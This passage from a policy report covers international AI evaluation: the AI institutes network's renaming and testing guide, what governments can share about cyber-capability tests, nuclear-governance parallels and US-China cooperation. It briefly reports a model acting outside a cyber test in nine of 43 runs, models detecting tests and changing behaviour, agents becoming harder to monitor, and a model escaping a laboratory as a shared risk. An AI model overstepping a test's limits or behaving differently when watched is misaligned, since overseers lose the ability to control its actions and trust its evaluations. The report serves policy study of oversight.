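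The United States stayed in the Network throughout. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among the attendees of the members' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, the month the report on agents appeared. Kenya had contributed to that report but is not on the list, so meeting attendance does not reliably show who did the testing.

The US center then hosted the December meeting in San Diego, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It also continued joint testing outside the Network, including a July 2026 review of Kimi K3 with the British institute.

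The founding members had said only that their work "may include" joint exercises, so "withdrew" also suggests a firmer commitment than the US had made. No public statement explains the American absence. The renaming of the US institute in June 2025 can't be the whole reason, because the institute's role had already become small by February. The change of administration in January and doubts about the institute's future may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

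Rost has better evidence for calling the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal", at least for joint tests. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025. But that gap applies to every member, and three institutes ran the last cyber tests without US involvement.

### How the members chose a new name

The Vancouver meeting was the members' first since the British and American institutes changed their names, which had caused speculation about the Network's direction (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*). Later in July, the head of the South Korean institute told MLex, a news service that covers regulation, that members had discussed renaming the Network as well, but some objected and the proposal failed (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). Members agreed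 to continue their research together despite growing differences between their governments.

In December the network's members accepted a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) quoted a draft document that described the change as a "re-focus" of priorities. The British government confirmed the change the next day. Its announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and added that public trust in AI was vital for adoption.

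These reasons explain the interest in measurement but not the removal of "safety", since the members had already worked on measurement under the old name for a year. The most plausible explanation is a compromise, although nobody involved has publicly confirmed one. Two of the most active founders no longer used the word "safety", most of the others still did, and every member could accept "measurement". The new name also especially suited the American center, which belongs to an agency that specialises in measurement and standards.

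The members did not choose "security", which would have matched the British name, and their later work does not treat it as the Network's main subject. The December announcement does not mention hostile states, weapons or criminals. A security focus would have raised awkward questions because some members are close intelligence partners and others are outside those arrangements, whereas better ways to score tests are useful to all of them.

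Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same time. The renaming probably did not cause this, since the South Korean official had said in July that Britain would take over the leadership from the United States after November. The British institute's main task as coordinator for 2026 was to turn the members' discussions into written guidance.

The two governments still describe the Network's purpose differently. British ministers emphasise trust and adoption. NIST wrote in February 2026 that the US center takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credited the center with founding the Network, although the center was still the US AI Safety Institute when the Network launched in November 2024.

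### From principles to guidance

In February 2026 the members published eight points on which they agreed. As UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it;
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
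- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- state the main findings in terms that non-specialists can understand;
- give estimates of uncertainty and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these points match lessons from the exercises. The three reading scores from November 2024 show why an evaluator must state which kind of performance a test measures, and the Canadian copyright example shows why culture belongs on the list.

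The members left five questions open, including how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone and how much information to disclose. They also did not settle whether evaluators should use a "risk model", a theory of how what they measure could lead to real harm. This is notable because the group had promised in 2024 to help societies understand the risks of AI. The practical argument for leaving the question open is that some tests, such as public benchmarks, measure only what a model can do.

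The members then wrote more detailed advice, which they completed for their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is a guide for outside evaluators who run existing tests and score them automatically. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American draft on benchmarks, and covers capability elicitation in more depth.

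Its most concrete advice is to divide the test questions into three sets. Evaluators use a few, perhaps two to five, to see how the model behaves. They use another 70% to 80% to adjust their instructions and settings, and don't look at the remaining 20% to 30% until the final scoring. Otherwise they may fit their instructions to particular questions and report a score that the model could not reach on new ones. If the set of questions is very large, the share used for adjustments can be smaller.

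The guide also tells evaluators to compare a judging model's verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample, a step that the results for Japanese and Telugu had shown to be necessary. It advises them to check whether models cheat, for instance by finding the answers online, and to report any signs that a model detected that it was being tested. It also advises checking whether the company hosting a model is running a weaker version of it.

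Testing advice can become outdated quickly. In July 2025, doubling the amount of text a model could write barely improved its results on hard cyber tasks. A year later, the guide referred evaluators to newer British research in which higher text limits did raise success rates.

### What the members gained and dropped

The table compares the four areas of 2024 with the results.

| Area | Plan in 2024 | Results by late 2026 |
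|---|---|---|
| Research | Study risks and capabilities | A research agenda on AI-generated content in 2025; later joint publications on how to evaluate AI |
| Testing | Common best practices, perhaps with joint exercises | Three exercises, with none published after July 2025; a written guide |
| Guidance | Shared approaches, such as interpreting tests | Advice on running tests and recording results; interpretation left out |
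| Inclusion | Help countries at all levels of development to take part | Tests in many languages and a principle on languages and cultures; still ten members |

The clearest gain is a guide that people outside the Network can use. A company in a country without an AI institute can follow it, and two evaluators who both follow it should find their scores easier to compare. The newest national body, the Australian AI Safety Institute, was soon taking part. It also contributed to the guide, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

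Some members published their own answers to the questions left open in February. Singapore wrote about testing complete AI systems, and Canada about what evaluators should disclose. France advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision a test should inform, run light tests first, and move to deeper ones only if they find something.

However, the guide leaves out much. Besides interpretation, it excludes attempts to defeat model safeguards, most agent-specific questions, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

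An evaluator could use the guide to measure how many flaws the model that finds software flaws can detect. The guide would not help judge whether the model's safeguards would stop a criminal, how much the model would help that criminal compared with an internet search, or how likely the model was to break into a server against instructions. It therefore leaves out important tests for both misuse and misalignment, and covers AI security no better than AI safety.

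The members had reasons to start small. New evaluators will probably begin with automated tests, and the guide refers them to other publications for several of the subjects it omits. The members said they might cover these subjects later. According to UK AISI, they planned after Seoul to work on agents next.

Adding guidance on how to interpret the scores will be harder. Two institutes that follow the guide may agree that a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks but disagree about whether that is dangerous and what a government should do about it. The EU AI Office's judgment could affect how it enforces the AI Act, while the US center has instructions to guard against foreign regulation of American technology. Limiting the guide to measurement allowed the members to work together without settling that dispute, but it also left each government to decide alone what the scores mean.

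## What can security-focused institutes tell one another?

Governments can agree on how to test a model more easily than they can share what the tests found. The Network's members can publish testing advice without revealing anything about a particular model. A warning that a new model can break into hospital networks would be more useful, but it could also help an attacker, and the institute that tested the model may have promised the developer not to share the results.

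Testers find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by building a realistic target, looking for instructions that bring out the model's best performance, and recording the steps that worked. A criminal who obtained those records could skip much of this work.

The promises of secrecy come from how institutes get access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute relies on companies' goodwill. A company could therefore stop cooperating if its test results reached a competitor through a foreign government.

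### Thurnherr's framework

Lara Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to give the Network. She first asks whether sharing would do any good, for example by building trust, helping countries agree about risks or saving other institutes from repeating work. If it would, she asks two questions about the danger:

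- Does the information include anything sensitive or proprietary, such as a company's trade secrets?
- If it leaked, could it help rival developers build more capable models, or increase risks to national security, including misuse?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case. If either answer is yes, it withholds the information from the Network for now, but may still give it to a trusted ally.

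Thurnherr applies these rules to broad types of information:

- **Share by default:** standards for evaluations, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute, and testing software.
- **Decide case by case:** unfinished research, forecasts of what future models will be able to do, detailed test methods, and results for models that are already on the market.
- **Withhold from the Network:** results for unreleased models, access to those models, model weights, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

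Some of the default sharing already happens. Several other national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

Sharing has risks besides leaks. Thurnherr warns that institutes could all adopt the same methods and therefore make the same mistakes. The joint testing exercise of November 2024 supports her warning, since the three institutes found faults in their scoring by comparing tests that each had run separately.

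Thurnherr's framework reflects the interests of the two countries she wrote it for. She counts a leak as harmful if it helps a rival developer catch up, even when nobody misuses the information. A French institute might welcome a leak that helped a French company. She also acknowledges that her categories are broad and that results on some subjects are much more sensitive than those on others.

### One finding in five pieces

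Suppose a developer gives the British institute a model six weeks before release, with its safeguards turned off. Testers run it against a simulated hospital network, starting each attempt with one stolen staff password. In seven of ten attempts, the model reaches the patient records without human help. The institute now has a test method, a set of tasks, an elicitation technique, a score and access to the model, and it can decide separately whether to share each one with other institutes.

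The test method is the easiest to share. It includes the starting point, the number of attempts and the rule that an attempt succeeds when the model opens a patient record. An attacker would learn little from this, while an institute in Kenya or Japan could use it to build its own test.

The tasks consist of the simulated network and the flaws that testers put into it. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share them, and here the decision depends on the flaws. If software makers have already fixed them, a leak would mainly spoil the test, because developers could train later models on the answers. If real hospitals still have one of the flaws, a leak could help someone attack them, and the institute should withhold that task.

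The elicitation technique might be a set of tools and instructions that raised the model's success rate from one attempt in ten to seven in ten. Thurnherr groups such techniques with the detailed methods that need a case-by-case decision. For cyberattacks, however, her question about leaks supports a stricter answer. If the technique leaked, an attacker might use it on models that are already public, so the institute should probably share it only with a close ally and not with the Network.

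The score of seven out of ten moves to a different class on the day the model is released. Before then, a leak could lead to theft of the model, and the institute could lose the developer's trust by sharing the score. After release, less remains secret, and the institute can decide case by case whether to share it.

Access to the model should also be withheld before release. After release, a foreign institute can buy access to the public version, but that version may refuse to attack the simulated hospital, so the institute would still need the developer's help to repeat the British test.

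Under these rules, the British institute must withhold the score from the Network before the release, when hospitals abroad would benefit most from the result because they would still have time to repair their computer networks. It could instead send a less detailed warning that advises foreign health ministries to stop relying on passwords alone, without naming the developer or describing the test. Thurnherr suggests that institutes might similarly share less detailed reports about cyberattacks on AI companies.

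### What changes when cyber results are secret

The American government now measures models' cyber abilities through a classified process. The table applies Thurnherr's classes to the hospital test and shows what would happen if the British government also classified its cyber results.

| Piece | Before release | After release | After release, with classified results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | Share | Share | Share general advice; withhold any secret threshold |
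| Tasks | Case by case; withhold flaws that hospitals still have | Same | Withhold |
| Elicitation technique | Withhold; perhaps share with an ally | Same | Withhold; share with an ally only through secure channels |
| Score | Withhold | Case by case | Withhold |
| Model access | Withhold | Public version on sale; version without safeguards still restricted | Same |

Classification matters most for sharing the score and the tasks. If these were classified, the institute's staff would need official permission to share them with anyone without clearance, even after the model went on sale. Staff could otherwise weigh the developer's wishes against the value of warning others.

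General advice on testing methods could remain public, as the American center's guidance has. But if the British government also kept secret the score at which it considers a model dangerous, a foreign institute could copy the whole test and still not know which results would concern British officials.

A government that receives a classified result from an ally normally needs the ally's permission to pass it on. Britain might therefore learn the result of an American test and be unable to warn Kenya. Britain could test the same model itself and share its own result, but only if it had access to the model.

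### The Canadian case for selective disclosure

In a post published by ISED, Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness by default combined with selective disclosure, a middle course between publishing everything and classifying the results. This means publishing a test's purpose and method while withholding details that would help an attacker.

Evaluators should always state which model and settings they tested, how uncertain the result is, and whether they have a conflict of interest. In the post's example of why uncertainty matters, a model solves 83 of 100 tasks, but its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. Another model that solves 87 may therefore be no better, and a government that saw only the two scores could worry about the wrong model.

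The Canadian institute would withhold data sets that contain instructions for weapons or cyberattacks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards, and part of any test set. Evaluators can explain how they built and checked a dangerous data set instead of sharing it, and perhaps add invented examples. For the hospital test, they could describe the size of the simulated network and the kinds of flaws in it without publishing the network itself.

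How much the institutes disclose also depends on the audience. The public needs enough detail to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies may receive more under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full details to fix the problem.

The Canadian institute is more willing than Thurnherr to trust the whole Network, and names its members as possible recipients of methods for defeating safeguards. Including them makes sense because a method that works in London will also work in Seoul, and an institute can't test for a method it doesn't know about. But each additional recipient increases the chance of a leak. In February, the members had left open the question of what to share, though UK AISI reported that they thought the question mattered less for harmless abilities.

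The British institute's August 2026 report on its cyber-testing incident is an example of such disclosure. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of 43 runs, with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. Other institutes can use these details to make their own tests safer, and an attacker would gain little from them.

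### Agreements between two governments

More than seven months before the Network's launch, the British and American institutes agreed to exchange information. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they planned to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a public model and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", subject to national laws and contracts.

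The reference to contracts matters because a company's agreement with one institute could prevent that institute from sharing its findings with the other. At first, Britain expected to be the one helping. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told TIME that the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute.

The two governments signed a new agreement in September 2025, after both institutes had changed their names. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) states that the agreement "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The agreement itself, published by the White House as *Memorandum of Understanding*, describes the institutes' shared mission as "to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange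 staff.

The AI part of the new memorandum does not mention safety or include a general promise to share information. But the 2024 promise may still stand, because the memorandum was not meant to alter existing agreements. The memorandum does not legally bind either government, and either can end it by giving notice. It was also to take effect only alongside progress on a wider economic deal, which linked cooperation on AI testing to trade.

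As written, these promises are hardly firmer than those of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members plan to share results from their own tests "as appropriate". In practice, if a developer has given both institutes access to the same unreleased model, they can compare results without revealing the model to anyone new, whereas some of the Network's ten members will usually not have seen it.

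Even this close partnership proved fragile in 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

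Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the first time the institute had been excluded from pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The companies had reason to take the request seriously because by July the administration was already deciding who could use their new models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

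The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing a British newspaper report of 11 October, said American developers could again give Britain early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the press reports of the request and of its reversal. But Kelly's article about Mythos 5.1 appeared on 9 September, so the disruption to the institute's work with Anthropic lasted more than a month.

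### Does a security label always reduce sharing?

The events of September seem to support the view that governments share less once they treat AI as a security matter. But security agencies have staff cleared to read secret material, secure ways to send it, and long practice in exchanging warnings about threats. A security body might therefore be able to give an ally the most dangerous parts of the hospital test, which a civilian institute without these resources would have to keep to itself.

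The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, already exchanges information about cyber threats. In June 2026 its members' cyber security agencies warned business leaders that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. They advised organisations to install security updates faster, replace unsupported software and limit access to critical systems. They named no model and gave no scores, much like the reduced warning that the British institute could send to foreign health ministries. The agencies described their partnership as "deep and transparent", but outsiders can't check how much they tell each other about particular models.

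Britain and Canada have since connected this channel to their AI institutes' work. In October 2026 they agreed to improve information sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They also planned regular exchanges on what advanced models can do and how to test them, and said they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

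The Canadian body, which still has "safety" in its name, can take part in this arrangement because Canada belongs to the alliance. France's INESIA has no such access, despite having "sécurité" in its name, because France is outside the alliance.

Treating AI as a security matter can allow a few allies to exchange more detail, even as other countries and the public learn less. But it does not guarantee that allies will share. The White House asked companies to make Britain wait, even though Britain had cleared staff, secure channels and an agreement with the American center.

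The American decision to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in testing could make results easier or harder to share. The NSA signed the Five Eyes statement in June, so it already has partners in Britain, Canada and Australia to whom it could send a classified score. But it may be less willing than a civilian center to share that score with anyone else.

### Who is left out?

Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes: Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other six are the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Some of them may receive secret information through other arrangements, but none can rely on the channel that Britain and Canada chose.

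New Zealand is in the opposite position. Its National Cyber Security Centre joined the June warning, as the centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) records, but the country is not a member of the Network. It may hear about a dangerous model through the alliance but have no part in the Network's discussions of how to test such models.

These boundaries have little to do with who needs a warning. A hospital in Nairobi may run the same software as one in Toronto, and a model that can use a flaw to break into one can probably break into the other. If the British institute shares details of the flaw only within the Five Eyes, the Toronto hospital may be able to repair its network weeks before the Nairobi hospital, which attackers could still break into in the meantime.

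The Network could instead set its own rules for sharing information. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that members decide which kinds of information to share and develop ways to do so. It also suggests tiers of membership, with a core of countries that have established institutes. Japan, Singapore and Kenya could qualify for this core, although none of them belongs to the Five Eyes. They would need secure systems and security-cleared staff before an ally trusted them with a working attack, but not to receive an early warning and a list of software to repair.

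## How does nuclear governance divide safety, security and inspection?

Governments have been deciding what to share about nuclear energy, and with whom, since the 1950s. Their main forum is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. Proposals for an international AI agency often use it as a model. The IAEA deals with accidents, theft and secret weapons programmes, and governments have given it very different powers over each.

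All three dangers can arise at one nuclear power plant. A cooling system failure is a problem of nuclear safety, while a gang stealing fuel or sabotaging a pump is a problem of nuclear security. The government itself may secretly move material from the plant into a weapons programme. Nuclear safeguards are the international checks against this, and they are unrelated to model safeguards in AI.

| | Safety | Security | Nuclear safeguards |
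|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Accidents | Theft and sabotage | Diversion of material to weapons |
| Legal basis | IAEA Statute; Convention on Nuclear Safety | Amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | IAEA Statute; Non-Proliferation Treaty; an agreement with each state |
| What the IAEA does | Writes standards and hosts peer reviews | Writes guidance, sends advisers on request and runs an incident database | Sends inspectors, checks records, installs seals and cameras |
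| What stays with the state | Licensing and regulating plants | Nearly everything, including threat assessment and guards | Declaring its material and letting inspectors in |
| What the public learns | National reports, unless a state objects | Guidance, incident totals and a press release after an advisory visit | Yearly conclusions, with little detail about individual plants |

### Safety: standards and peer review

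The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, authorises it to write safety standards. Governments turned some of the agency's advice into law through the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996. According to the IAEA (2024), the convention's obligations come largely from safety principles that the agency published in 1993. For example, each country must have safety laws and a regulator, and must prepare for emergencies.

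Governments check one another's work through peer review:

1. Each government writes a national report on how it meets its obligations.
2. Other governments read the report and send written questions.
3. The government answers them, then presents its report to a group of countries and takes more questions.
4. The group agrees on a review of the country, including challenges it faces and suggestions for improvement.

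The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) shows how this worked in April 2026. Governments had sent 5,481 written questions, and all but 79 received an answer. The groups identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions. But 33 of the 98 parties asked no written questions, and 13 submitted no report, though the missing reports matter less because none of those 13 countries has a nuclear power plant.

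A more serious weakness is that reviewers depend on each government to report accurately and completely. The IAEA records that the parties acknowledged this. Reviewers can notice a gap in a report, but the convention gives them no inspectors to look for faults the government has left out.

The process is fairly open. Twelve governments had published their reports on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting. The IAEA publishes each remaining report 90 days after the meeting unless the government that wrote it objects.

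The AI network's guide to automated testing is something like the nuclear safety standards. The network has no equivalent of nuclear peer review, because its members do not have to report to each other on how they oversee AI.

### Security: a national duty

Governments were slower to accept international rules on security. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979, originally required protection only during international transport. NTI explains that governments regarded protection at home as a domestic matter. They reconsidered after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2005 they adopted an amendment that covers civilian nuclear plants and material in domestic use. It took effect only in May 2016. According to the IAEA's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) and its Amendment*, the convention and its amendment are still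 the only binding international commitments on physical protection.

Even the stronger version of the convention leaves most of the work to governments. Under the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), responsibility for physical protection within a country "rests entirely with that State". Each government must protect its material and plants against theft and sabotage, pass the necessary laws and appoint an authority to enforce them. It must also apply twelve general principles as far as is "reasonable and practicable". One of these recommends inspections, which the country carries out itself. A government can choose whether to ask others for advice on protecting its domestic plants. The convention does not apply to military material.

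Governments that want such advice can invite a team of foreign experts through the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The team compares the country's laws and practices with international guidance. If the government agrees, the team also visits plants and reviews computer security. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)* describes the resulting reports as "highly confidential", and the public gets a press release.

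The IAEA also runs the Incident and Trafficking Database, which covers lost, stolen and smuggled radioactive material. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023), any country can join, but members do not have to report anything. The IAEA encourages countries to report within 24 hours but acknowledges that they rarely do. Participating countries can see individual reports, while the public mostly sees totals. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives a total of 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. More than half of the thefts happened during authorised transport, which is useful to know and can be published without identifying any badly guarded plant.

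The convention contains one firmer duty towards other countries. A government that learns of a credible threat of sabotage against a foreign plant must decide on suitable steps to inform that country as soon as possible, though it need not reveal anything that would endanger its own security. A country that receives confidential information under the convention needs the sender's consent to pass it on. Governments have therefore combined a duty to warn with the same kind of secrecy that limits what AI institutes can share.

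### Safeguards: inspection by consent

The IAEA Statute gives inspectors strong rights, including "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material (Rockwood, 2013, *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*). But these provisions are "not self-executing" (Rockwood, 2013), so a country that joins the IAEA must still consent to inspection separately, usually in a safeguards agreement.

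Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The rules are looser for the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, which include Britain and the United States. According to the IAEA (2021), these states volunteer a list of plants, and the agency chooses which to inspect.

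Inspectors rely mainly on accounting. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 200 and ships out 150. It should then hold 550. If inspectors measure only 530, they have to find out whether the difference comes from measurement error, accidental loss or diversion. Seals and cameras help them detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

This method works badly if a government never declares the material. Iraq had a safeguards agreement and still ran a secret weapons programme, which was discovered in the early 1990s. The IAEA found it could make some of the necessary improvements under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. In 1997 its board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Each government then had to decide whether to accept it. In 2024,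 by the IAEA's count, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had a protocol in force. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137.

If a government breaks its agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council and suspend its privileges as a member, but the agency cannot force its way into a plant. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported in November that Iran had not let inspectors into the sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remained unaccounted for. Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

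The safeguards agreement was still of some use. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without declarations and access, it would be unable to conclude that no nuclear material had been diverted (IAEA 2026). Other governments could treat the missing conclusion as a warning. If there had been no agreement, Iran could have kept inspectors out without breaking any promise to admit them.

### Why security brings few international powers

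Security advice and inspection differ because they are meant to stop different parties. A security adviser helps a government stop thieves and saboteurs, while a safeguards inspector checks whether the government itself is breaking a promise. Inspection would therefore have little value if the government could decide what the inspector saw. Governments also have good reason to keep security advice secret, because a published list of security weaknesses would help thieves.

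Governments created nuclear inspection rights by writing them into treaties and agreements, not by declaring nuclear material a security matter, though they had good reason to regard it as one. When they wrote a treaty on physical protection, they kept the main responsibility for themselves.

British ministers likewise gained no right to examine AI models in other countries when they put "security" in their institute's name. The tests run by the US National Security Agency help the United States judge dangers to itself, but give no other government a right to see the results. Whether they called the work safety, security or measurement, the Network's members would need an agreement to inspect one another's AI developers. It would have to set out what inspectors could see and what would happen if a government refused.

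### How far the comparison holds for AI

Nuclear material has a mass and a location, which makes accounting possible. If someone steals ten kilograms of uranium, the stock falls by ten kilograms. But someone who steals an AI model can copy its weights and leave the original in place, so a stock count would find nothing missing.

A model's abilities are harder to measure than uranium, even when evaluators have access to the model. In the Network's first joint exercise, three institutes got different reading scores for the same model. Some models also detect tests and change their behaviour, which uranium cannot do. Rost argues that oversight only works if overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee, and that full access to a model's weights and training records is not enough for this. That is a hypothesis based on one person's ratings of six cases, but the British institute's finding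 that agents are becoming harder to monitor gives it some support.

Inspectors could count some physical things, such as the computer chips in a data centre, and might learn from this where a company could train a large model. They would still not know whether the finished model could break into a hospital's computer systems or would obey an instruction to stop.

The division into three functions also fits AI less neatly. In the nuclear field, a worn-out pump, a cut fence and a false set of accounts usually leave different evidence, although the nuclear incident database has a separate group for cases whose intent nobody has determined. Such cases may be more common with AI, because misuse, accidents and misalignment can all arise from the same model. The British cyber tests that went wrong in 2026 were meant to measure misuse but exposed misalignment as well. Separate bodies for misuse and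 misalignment might each have seen only half of the problem. The IAEA handles all three functions but has different powers for each, and an AI body could be set up the same way.

Governments could peer-review one another's AI laws, tests and incidents without a precise measure of a model's abilities. But nuclear reviewers ask about national regulators that can license plants. The American center and the British institute have no licensing power, so reports from those two countries would partly describe what companies had agreed to do. The EU would have more to report because of its AI Act.

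Under the physical protection convention, governments should keep the authority that enforces nuclear security effectively independent of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. That principle would be awkward for the American center, which tests models from companies whose interests it also represents abroad. The IAEA doesn't fully separate promotion from oversight either, because under its Statute it must spread the benefits of atomic energy as well as check for misuse.

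The duty to warn would transfer to AI most easily, because it would not need inspectors or an agreed scale of danger. Under a similar treaty, if British testers found that a new model could break into Kenyan hospitals' computers, Britain would have to take steps to warn Kenya. Britain would choose those steps, and could withhold the working attack and any information that threatened its own security. Even so, this duty would be firmer than the Network's present plan to share results "as appropriate".

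Inspection would be the hardest of the three to apply to AI. A treaty could give foreign inspectors the right to enter a data centre and test a model there, but governments would have to agree on which abilities or behaviour to forbid, and how to test for them, before a result could count as a violation. The Network's guide does not yet even cover how to interpret a score.

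## Can rival states cooperate under a security label?

An inspection treaty among the Network's ten members would not cover China, whose companies build some of the most capable open models. China signed the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Six months later it did not endorse the Seoul statement on cooperation between institutes, and it has not joined the Network. Security mandates make joint testing with China harder because they treat China as a possible source of danger. But they also cover some dangers that worry both Beijing and Washington, so a security label does not rule out all cooperation.

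In February 2025 several universities and research bodies in China formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the institutes abroad. It began as a coalition of existing organisations rather than a government testing laboratory. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also mention a set of voluntary commitments from a think tank under China's industry ministry, which 17 companies initially signed. China and the United States were among the 30 countries that backed the first international scientific report on AI safety, published in May 2024.

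### When a rival is the subject of a test

Each member of the Network benefits if the others test models well. A national security body also has to find out what hostile states can do, and the American center has reviewed several Chinese models without a Chinese partner.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic worked with the center on weaknesses it found in their systems. DeepSeek could read about its weaknesses in the center's public report but could not run the private tests to check whether a repair had worked. A clinic in Brazil that used DeepSeek's model would have been safer if the center and DeepSeek had worked together.

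Access is also unequal, because American testers can freely download an open Chinese model, while Chinese testers need permission to examine an unreleased American one. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists China's access to American models among the issues the two governments still have to settle. The Trump administration treated such access as a danger in 2026. It pressed Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

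### Interests that rivals share

Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Such a detonation could have started a war that endangered both countries. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

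AI gives the United States and China similar reasons to cooperate. Before the two countries held talks in September 2026, American officials wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Later that month, according to the Chinese account of their meeting, President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, discusses shared concerns about cyber and biological risks.

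A security mandate could therefore help states cooperate on misuse, but cooperation depends on who the attacker is. Suppose a criminal gang uses a Chinese company's online model to break into an American hospital. The company's records might identify the gang, and Beijing would lose little by helping. If the attackers worked for the Chinese state, the United States would reveal that it had detected the operation by asking Beijing for those records. American officials will often have to decide whether to ask before they know which case they face.

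Rival governments can cooperate more easily against biological terrorism, since neither could expect an epidemic to stay within the other's borders. Both also have an interest in keeping control of their own AI systems. A model that escaped from a laboratory in one country could reach computers in the other, and neither army would have any use for a weapon it couldn't control.

Former American officials have given a more competitive reason for safety talks, which is that they offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may win support in Washington for the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

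### Which work is safest to share?

Bucknall and 21 colleagues, including Lara Thurnherr and Yoshua Bengio, tried to separate safer kinds of cooperation from more dangerous ones and identified four risks. Joint research could make AI models more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about important national technology, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

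They then considered how far each risk applied to four kinds of work. The table combines the first two risks.

| Kind of work | More capable models or a stronger rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely if a method only confirms claims already made | Possible, for example if inspectors see a data centre's security systems | A rival could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
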